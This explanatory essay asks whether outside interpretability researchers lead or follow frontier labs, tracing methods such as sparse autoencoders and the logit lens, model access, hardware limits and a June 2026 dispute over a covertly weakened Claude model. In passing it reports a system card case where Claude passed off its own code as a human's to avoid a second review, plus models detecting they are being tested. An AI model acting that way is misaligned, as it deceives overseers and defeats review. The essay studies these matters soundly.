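# Does Independent Interpretability Research Lead or Follow the Frontier AI Labs?

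## What would count as leading or following?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. Some of this research is done at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and some at universities, nonprofits and start-ups or by volunteers on their own computers. The outside research both leads and follows the labs. Outsiders originated several of the field's basic methods, or reached them independently, but the labs have had more influence over which methods everyone else then worked on. Nobody has measured the balance, so this answer relies on records of when particular methods and findings appeared.

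### What interpretability researchers study

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers. Its weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends, and a large model has billions of them. Its activations change with every input. For each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, the model computes a new list of numbers at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token also has a vector that passes through all the layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

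A model's internals are its weights and activations. Users of commercial chatbots cannot see either, so researchers outside the labs work mostly on open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

None of these numbers is labelled. Researchers usually break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software. Single neurons, which seem the natural parts to start with, often respond to several unrelated things. Because of this problem, called polysemanticity, many researchers look for features instead. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as any interpretable property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve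 in an image. A circuit is a set of features whose connections together carry out a task.

One well-known success of interpretability research is explaining how a language model can continue a repeating sequence such as ABABA with B. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) summarises the process. Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) search for an earlier A, and others attend to whatever came after it. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. Sharkey and colleagues mention a stranger algorithm, in which a small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. They hope that understanding a model's internals will let people monitor them for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit them, or predict how the model will act in untested situations.

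A few tools come up constantly:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, to find out whether they carry a given piece of information, such as a word's part of speech.
- A lens turns an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words, which gives an early look at where the prediction is heading.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret.
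- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more or less likely to refuse a request.

### Who does the work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, whose affiliations give a fair idea of the mix of institutions in the field. Five list a frontier lab, three of them Anthropic and two Google DeepMind, though one of the three at Anthropic did the work before joining the company. None lists OpenAI. Nine are at universities, including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. Six work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and six at other research organisations, including EleutherAI, FAR AI and Timaeus. Two are at start-ups (Goodfire and Leap Laboratories) and one is at MATS, a fellowship programme. The list is not a census of the field, since Apollo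 Research put the review together on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences.

These groups work under different conditions. Lab teams can study the internals of their employers' models. University groups have doctoral students and are used to peer review. The nonprofits and start-ups are mostly young. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of 323 events, records a wave of new interpretability organisations in 2024, including Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research. Fellows are usually newcomers who spend a few months on a project under an experienced mentor, sometimes one from a lab. The winter 2025 round of MATS had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors, with a ten-week research phase. Volunteers write blog and forum posts in their spare time. One of them, writing as nostalgebraist, introduced the first widely used lens, the logit lens, in 2020.

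People also move between the groups, and the groups meet. A summer 2024 MATS fellow co-founded Decode Research. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic jointly invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting on the field's next five years. Potts (2025), an academic participant, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for the meeting.

"Independent" has a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, an independent researcher is anyone whose research no frontier lab directs, including academics, nonprofit staff and people at start-ups. In the narrow sense, it is someone with no institutional affiliation. Of those 29 authors, 24 gave an address outside the labs, but none of them is independent in the narrow sense, because they all gave an institution.

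### Two communities, one field

Two groups of researchers began studying the interpretability of language models separately, and they have argued ever since about who did what first. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the fullest account, though they are parties to the dispute, since papers they published in 2019 belong to the older literature they describe.

The older community came out of natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that studies how computers process human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. They first studied recurrent networks, which transformers later replaced. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 ACL, a leading NLP conference, gave interpretability its own track. They trained probes, drew attention maps, studied individual neurons, and altered networks' internals to see what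 changed.

The newer community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The term distinguished their work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which other researchers had begun to distrust. Members of the team then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. People from outside NLP, some of them from outside machine learning, gathered around them, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 this community shared most of its results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong, and Discord and Slack channels. Some members argued against publishing at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.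 Many NLP researchers did not know that the community existed.

When the newcomers started submitting to academic conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing existing work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one new paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. The complaint had some basis, since popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their survey of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and beginners who rely on them may not learn about anything earlier.

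The older community has a strong claim to have developed many of the field's techniques first, and the newer one to have introduced the ambition of recovering whole algorithms from a network. The field's name certainly came from Olah. Saphra and Wiegreffe also accept that the approach was new within computer vision, and that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads by explaining how pairs of them interact. But they see the work on language models generally as a direct continuation of what NLP researchers were already doing. Steering vectors, for example, build on the arithmetic on word vectors that a system called word2vec made popular in 2013. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight than the older methods had. That is a claim about quality, and it doesn't change which community developed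 the techniques first.

Anthropic's team and unpaid forum writers both belong to the newer community, so the division between the two communities doesn't match the one between labs and outsiders. Proof that an academic group reached a result before Anthropic therefore supports the case for independent research only in the wide sense, and a finding about forum writers is weak evidence about universities.

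### Three tests and seven roles

To show that one group led another, a case history has to establish who published first, whether others took up the work, and whether they would have done the same thing anyway.

Activation patching shows how much the answers can differ. Researchers using this technique copy an activation from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. A 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, credited the technique to a paper published that year on editing facts inside language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. The 2020 papers have priority, but readers of the guide would have learned to credit the technique to a later paper, and nobody can say whether they would have devised it unaided.

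Publication dates make both outsiders and labs look later than they were. For outsiders, this happens because conference versions can appear months after a first posting, and forum posts often never reach a research database. Labs hold results back, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes company findings as increasingly staying internal. Even the earliest public date therefore shows only who disclosed an idea first, and a lab may have had it well before an outsider published it.

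Uptake means documented later use, either by another group that builds its method on the result or by a company that relies on it to assess a model's safety. A passing citation is not enough. Success among researchers and success in practice can come years apart. In August 2025 Potts had no example of interpretability clearly helping to make AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, engineers found and fixed the problem, as far as the public knew, without analysing circuits or activations. By 2026 interpretability was part of release testing. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, contributed to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, they detected that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real-world traffic.

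The hardest thing to establish is whether the followers would have reached the same result anyway, because that concerns events that never happened. The best evidence is two groups reaching the same result without knowing of each other's work, as happened with SAEs for language models in 2023. A statement by the later group about where its idea came from also helps. Without either, any answer is a judgement of plausibility.

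Researchers can also contribute in quite different ways, and only some of these amount to leading.

| Role | What it consists of | Does it count as leading? |
|---|---|---|
| Originating | Publishing a method or finding first | Yes, if others take it up |
| Discovering at the same time | Reaching a result without knowledge of another group's work on it | No, for either group |
| Replicating | Repeating a published result, often on another model | No |
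| Extending | Improving a method or carrying it to new cases | Only for the part that is new, if others take that up |
| Criticising | Showing that a method fails or a finding does not hold | Yes, if others change course |
| Building tools | Releasing code, trained SAEs or models for others to use | Yes, if the tool shapes what others study |
| Popularising | Naming, explaining or publicising an idea | It leads attention, but earns no credit for the idea |

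The logit lens is a clear case of originating. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers adopted it quickly, and they list several extensions, including the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and the future lens, which tries to predict later tokens from an earlier activation. Criticism can also have an effect, as doubts about saliency maps were part of the reason Olah wanted a separate name for circuit analysis.

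Popularising is the role most easily mistaken for originating. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the newer community, and they cite eleven follow-ups to its 2023 results with SAEs. They also cite NLP research on sparse encodings going back to 2018. Anthropic clearly led in drawing attention to SAEs, but the number of follow-ups doesn't measure how much of the idea was its own.

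Famous successes are a biased sample for all these purposes. People remember the logit lens because it worked, but nobody keeps a list of forum posts from the same year whose ideas were useless, or good but unnoticed. A history can make outsiders look like leaders by collecting their successes, or like followers by collecting their follow-ups to Anthropic papers. Labs also have failed projects that they never published. Catalogues can be biased too. *A genealogy of AI safety* has more events for Anthropic in 2024–2026 than for any other organisation, but it warns that its event counts reflect how thoroughly someone collected them. A case history can show that outsiders are able to lead, but not how often they do.

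### What the published counts measure

A proper count would solve that problem, and several existing counts come close. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from five companies (the three frontier labs plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 were academic and 383 corporate, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across generative AI research as a whole, corporate papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers 22.

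That is good evidence of which work gets attention, but poor evidence of where ideas originate. Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that citations do not account for originality, and that academia often establishes the concepts that companies then refine. Interpretability is only one of their eight categories of safety work. The comparison also has no group for nonprofits, fellows or volunteers, so we cannot use it to judge independent researchers in the wide sense, let alone the narrow one.

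*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, does include fellowships. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and found 2,328 on AI safety, with interpretability the largest topic at 657. Its breakdown by organisation covers safety papers of every kind, and the ranking depends heavily on the rule for assigning them:

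| Organisation | Safety papers it led | Safety papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | not given |
| Mila (a Canadian academic institute) | 46 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | not given | 74 |
| Anthropic | not given | 51 |

MATS ranks first when each paper is credited to the organisation that presumably led it, partly because the rule credits a fellowship even if it appears only in the acknowledgments, but credits a company only if it supplied the leading authors. When every affiliation is counted, the labs rank first. Google DeepMind has 42 papers by the first method and 107 by the second, which suggests that lab researchers often join papers that someone else leads. This is a reason to distrust any sharp division between work done inside and outside the labs.

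Other counts cover only one side or don't focus on interpretability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 company papers into research categories, with no outside group for comparison. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) comes closer because it traced particular ideas through the citation network and examined how far their spread depended on who had published them. It covers AI research in general, but someone could apply the same technique to SAEs or lenses.

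Counts of the field's papers are useful background, but they depend heavily on the search. For 2024 alone, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 27 at five major conferences, and *A genealogy of AI safety* found 257 in a broader search of preprints. In 2025, the last two counts rose to 100 and 657. Yet interpretability's share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Paper counts could grow this way whether independent researchers were pursuing their own ideas or developing the labs' latest ones.

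None of these studies measures who follows whom in interpretability. It would help most to know whether papers from the established safety organisations cite independent ones, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves that check for future work.

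## What can outsiders not do without the labs' models and compute?

Outside researchers can run nearly every standard interpretability experiment on an open-weights model, but almost none on Claude, GPT or Gemini. They also need hardware that can hold the model, and the largest open models are too big for what most academic groups own. Both limits affect who leads, because researchers can't be the first to discover something inside a model they cannot examine.

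### Four kinds of access

Most outsiders can see only the text a closed model produces. *The Fabric*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared American research facility, contrasts NDIF's service with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter any of the computation in between. Outsiders can still run experiments on behaviour. A researcher can ask a model to explain its answer, change a detail in the prompt that the explanation left out, and see whether the answer changes. If a mechanism found in an open model ought to cause a particular error, the researcher can look for the same error in a closed one. Finding it is weak evidence that the closed model has the same mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same error.

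Safety filters can distort even these tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

A researcher who can download a model's weights can run the model, record every activation, and use probes, lenses, SAEs, steering vectors and activation patching. The researcher can also compute gradients, which show how much a small change in any activation would alter the output, or train the model further and compare it with the original. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish some open-weights models, gpt-oss and Gemma, alongside their closed ones, while Anthropic offers Claude only as a service.

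A researcher who has only a model's final weights has to guess how training made it the way it is. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weights releases from fully open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, which come with their training data and code. When the developers also publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), a researcher can load them in order and watch a circuit form. A researcher can also search the training data for documents that might have produced a feature, then retrain a small model without them to see whether the feature still appears.

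Few developers release fully open models. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI asks for. The exceptions include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code. But most fully open models are much smaller than the best open-weights ones.

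Only a lab's staff can study its unreleased models, its training runs and the incidents that happen inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes an experiment that needed this access. Anthropic's researchers searched the model's activations for "grader awareness", meaning signs that the model was taking into account how its work would be graded. They found that it increased during training and was more common in some sets of coding tasks than in others. They then steered the model away from it, which changed how the model communicated. An outsider would need the weights, the snapshots saved during training and the training tasks to repeat this experiment.

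The same document describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. An interpretability researcher would want to see the activations from that moment, but only Anthropic can obtain them.

### What the hardware has to hold

Suppose a researcher saves a model's activations to train an SAE on one layer. If the layer produces 4,608 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 9.2 terabytes. Saving every layer of a 46-layer model would take about 424 terabytes. The researcher can avoid the storage by recomputing activations as the SAE needs them, but then has to run the model again for each new attempt. Ready-made SAEs such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope make this unnecessary for a few models.

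By comparison, each layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, produces 768 numbers per token. Storing one layer's output for a hundred million tokens takes 154 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

The other constraint is memory, because a model has to fit in the memory of the chips it runs on to run at a reasonable speed. Data-centre chips commonly have 80 gigabytes. The table assumes one byte per parameter. Most of the model sizes are in the models' names, and Tunguz (2026) gives those of Inkling and Kimi K3, two open-weights models released in July 2026.

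| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.12 gigabytes | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 gigabytes | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 gigabytes | 6 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 975 gigabytes | 13 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |

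These figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for activations, and still more for gradients. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so thirteen chips require two servers. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory needed to load the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, but the researcher still has to load all 235 billion. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the figures in the table but slightly change the model under study.

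A student with one good chip can therefore do a complete study of Gemma 4 31B, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. The same student can download Kimi K3 for free but won't have the hardware to run it.

### Sharing the machines

NDIF exists to solve this problem. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash et al., 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment using NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. NNsight can record the experiment's steps (for example, read the activation at one layer, add a vector to it and continue) and send them to NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded. The servers carry out the steps and return the results, so the experiment doesn't have to run on the researcher's own machine.

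Many people can use one loaded copy of a model at once, and a task may take a fraction of a second. Ordinary supercomputers handle larger jobs and aren't set up for this kind of sharing. Researchers can also develop a method on a small model at home and then run the same code on a large one.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the available models, and users can request others, including training checkpoints. Granted AI, a directory of grants, describes NDIF as a $9 million facility funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its hardware is part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its supporters include the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing time.

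NDIF still has little memory compared with what the newest open models need. It lists one server with eight H200 chips and six servers with four A40 chips each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an A40 has 48, so NDIF has about 2.3 terabytes in total. Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would not fit on the H200 server.

Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware, but NSF pays for NDIF's shared chips, and NDIF reserves them for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Researchers with no institution would need to find a collaborator first, so the people with the least compute of their own are the most likely to be ineligible.

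NDIF doesn't provide access to closed models, but its director, David Bau, has proposed that it could. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) suggested that companies let outsiders run experiments on closed models the way NDIF users do on open ones. The company would keep its weights, monitor what people did and limit how much data they could download. Outsiders could then patch, probe and steer a frontier model without being able to copy it. The download limit would hinder some work, such as training SAEs. One layer's activations for a billion tokens take up 9.2 terabytes, so researchers would have to train their SAEs inside the company's system.

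The proposal was a submission to the US government by people who stood to gain from it, including Bau and co-founders of the interpretability organisations Goodfire and Transluce.

Outsiders currently get narrower access from the labs. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself, but gave several versions of the model to external testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some versions lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The system card's headings credit outside groups with tests of hacking ability, AI research ability and misaligned behaviour, but not with the analyses of the model's internals. An outsider who wants to do that work usually has to join the company or collaborate with someone there.

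### How far behind are the models outsiders can open?

By most 2026 estimates, the best open-weights models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The difference in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

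The lag is longer for some skills. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly. The UK's AISI found the open model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. FutureSearch reports a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind, at eight months.

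These comparisons leave out models that labs have kept entirely private. Lab researchers can start work on a model before outsiders know it exists, so their real head start is longer than the published lag.

Two models with similar test scores can still work differently inside. Findings about the architecture they share are the most likely to transfer, such as those about induction heads, because nearly all current language models have attention heads. Methods seem to transfer even more widely than findings, including to systems that differ from chatbots far more than chatbots differ from one another. Bau and colleagues point out that researchers have used interpretability to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and teach them to grandmasters. They also note that researchers have used it to find tens of thousands of features in Evo 2, a model of biological sequences.

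A finding that depends on how a company trained its model is much less likely to carry over to another company's model. Grader awareness varied between sets of tasks within the training of a single Anthropic model, so a rate measured in an open Chinese model would be a poor guide to the rate in Claude. The exact directions that represent a concept are also much less likely to carry over, because each model learns its own.

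Some behaviour may also depend on abilities that open models don't have yet. Outsiders mostly have to wait to study it. If the current lag holds, they can expect an open model with similar abilities in less than a year, although the labs will have moved on to a newer one by then.

The only sure way to find out whether a result transfers from one model to another is to repeat the experiment on both. A lab can do this with any outside result, but outsiders don't have the access to the lab's model that they would need, so they depend on the lab to run the test and publish the answer.

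Access can also decide what people study. In early 2025, according to Bau and colleagues, interpretability research on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, centred on R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released that model's weights. OpenAI had deployed reasoning models earlier, and Bau and colleagues considered them better, but OpenAI gave researchers no access to their internals. OpenAI released an open-weights model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

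### The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

By 2026 outsiders also depended on the labs for AI agents. Interpretability experiments are mostly code, and agents now write and run much of it. For instance, agents carried out some of the outside experiments on Anthropic's Jacobian lens. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after Fable 5 came out, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents.

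Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In a few paragraphs of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself without telling users that the help was weakened, whereas it openly switched users to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Anthropic expected the undisclosed weakening to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

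The system card, as quoted in the essay, named three possible ways to weaken the model's answers: altering the user's prompt, retraining a small part of the model, and using steering vectors. Anthropic was therefore prepared to use steering vectors, a technique from interpretability research, to make its model less useful to some users, possibly including interpretability researchers.

It cited safety, saying it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. The essay also gives a plausible reason for the secrecy. People trying to get around a filter usually learn from seeing when it blocks them, which they can't do if the filter is hidden.

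Anthropic had not named interpretability as a target, but training an SAE on a large model uses much of the same software as training the model, so interpretability researchers could not tell whether the filter would catch them. The essay's author asked friends who worked on safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. The essay also points to a public comment by Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher. This evidence shows lost trust within one circle of researchers over a single day. These accounts document no interpretability experiment that the safeguard spoiled, though such a case would be very hard to document because the safeguard was hidden.

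Other critics objected more broadly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, said concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a company worried about runaway progress should instead stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it.

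Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Under the revised system card of June 11, people using Claude's apps get an answer from Opus and are told so. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

The restriction itself stayed in place. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) that it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert complained in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers the model without these safeguards. Anthropic had warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. One commenter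 on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

Hidden restrictions hamper research much more than visible ones. Suppose an outsider asks an agent to replicate a lab's result and the replication fails. The result may be wrong, the agent may have made a mistake, or a safeguard may have weakened its work. A researcher who can see the safeguard can rule out the last explanation or repeat the experiment with another model. If the safeguard is hidden, every negative result becomes slightly suspect, which weakens the criticism of lab findings that outsiders are well placed to provide.

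Even a visible restriction leaves Anthropic's staff and outsiders with different tools. Anthropic's examples of how its staff used Mythos 5 internally include an investigation of a steering direction. Its employees could use the company's strongest model for interpretability work, while an outsider who made a similar request might get Opus instead. How much this matters depends on how often the filter stops such requests, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have published that figure for interpretability.

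### Does private research make outside safety work ineffective?

Pessimists about independent research have a strong case. The models that most need checking are closed, and the labs see them first, have their training histories, and can study them with better agents. On this view, anything outsiders discover about an open model is either already known to the labs or may not be true of the closed ones. Bau and colleagues come close to this position when they write that closed interfaces are strangling progress.

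Interpretability discoveries do not always require a frontier model. Researchers found the modular-addition algorithm in a transformer small enough to train on one chip, and a volunteer developed the logit lens on GPT-2. Small models also had an advantage, since a researcher can test every part of one and repeat the experiment many times. Criticism can take even less compute. If someone claims that a method always reveals what a model is computing, one clear failure in a small model refutes the claim.

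Open models have also become good enough for questions that once required a lab's models. Studying how a model represents the fact that it is being tested, for example, requires a model that can recognize a test, and one about four months behind the frontier may well be able to. The obstacle is then hardware, which money can buy. NDIF could host Kimi K3 with a few more servers, but public funding can't give researchers access to Claude's activations without Anthropic's consent.

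Without a lab's help, outsiders cannot do one important kind of safety work, which is checking whether a particular closed model is safe. An outsider can invent a better detector for hidden motives and show that it works on five open models. But someone at Anthropic has to run the detector on Claude to find out whether Claude has such motives, and the public learns the answer only if the company reports it. Outsiders also can't replicate Anthropic's own interpretability results, such as its finding that grader awareness rose during training, unless the company lets them examine the model.

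## Who first applied sparse autoencoders to language models?

In December 2022, Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, published what seem to be the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a language model's activations. Anthropic had described the underlying problem three months earlier and listed this family of methods among the possible solutions. The first convincing results came from a small outside team in September 2023 and from Anthropic that October.

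### More concepts than neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). A common explanation is superposition. A model may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three or more that point well away from each other. Each feature then slightly disturbs the others, which a model can tolerate if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

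If this is right, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does so with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, they compute:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than x has numbers, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

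loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from few features. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two terms.

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers, and the model stores three features, French, law and cookery, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and the constants are zero. A token about law, at strength 2, produces the activation (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets −1.2, 2 and −0.56. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the SAE represents the two numbers as three feature strengths, (0, 2, 0), with only law active. The decoder turns these back into (−1.2,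 1.6).

This works because only one feature is active. When French and law are both active at strength 1, they add up to (0.4, 0.8), and the encoder outputs 0.4 for each instead of 1.

The penalty also trains SAEs to underestimate every active feature, an error researchers call shrinkage. With λ at 0.2, reconstructing the law token perfectly gives a loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If the SAE sets the feature to 1.9 instead, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a lower total of 0.39. Several later designs aimed to fix shrinkage.

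### Before the name caught on

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex represents images. Language researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, and at least one group did so with a sparse autoencoder.

Olshausen was also an author of the first well-known application of dictionary learning to a transformer, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The team worked mainly at Berkeley, with two members at Facebook's AI laboratory. They learned one set of directions for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from Google. Instead of an encoder, they used an optimisation algorithm that searched for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation, which is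 slower than an SAE's single step.

In the lowest layer, one of their directions responded to the word "left" in any sense, but by layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier using that one direction identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

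Researchers disagree about whether this counts as solving superposition. Recovering superposed features requires more directions than dimensions. Yun and colleagues described their set of directions as typically larger than the number of dimensions, while Bricken and colleagues later described the same set as smaller. Either way, academics had found interpretable sparse directions in a transformer before Anthropic published any interpretability research.

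Anthropic's main contribution to the next step was to demonstrate superposition in tiny networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained these networks to compress artificial features and then recover them. One network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it represented more of them, which caused some interference between them.

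The paper credited earlier researchers with the idea of superposition and claimed only to be the first clear demonstration of it in neural networks. It outlined three responses but did not choose among them: build models without superposition, use sparse coding to find the directions after training, or combine the two.

### Conjecture's unfinished report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture took up the second option. Their forum post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) opens by citing Anthropic's results as the motivation. They created artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and checked whether an SAE could find the features. They were slightly surprised that it could. The method worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with up to eight times as many learned features as real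 ones, so researchers would not need the more elaborate algorithms.

The SAEs did much worse on a language model, a small six-layer transformer the team had trained. SAEs of different sizes learned different features, so the team could not tell whether any of the features were real. They published the results as preliminary so that others could start work. They also gave a very tentative estimate that the model held more than 100,000 features, and warned that extracting all the features of a large model might cost more than training it. By the end of the post, they were increasingly attracted to building models without superposition instead. Anthropic spent considerable time on this and gave it up because neurons could respond to several things even in networks with no superposition.

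Conjecture was therefore the first to apply SAEs to a language model, but not the first to get them to work. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The team had also scaled the sparsity penalty incorrectly. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith, a grant-funded researcher, noticed the mistake while working on the follow-up study.

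Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and Robert Huben replicated parts of the report and extended it in mid-2023. On July 5, Smith posted more than 600 features from a small language model that each seemed to have a single meaning. On July 17, Cunningham posted evidence that SAE features were easier to interpret than the alternatives. Both posts came out more than two months before Anthropic's paper.

### The two papers of autumn 2023

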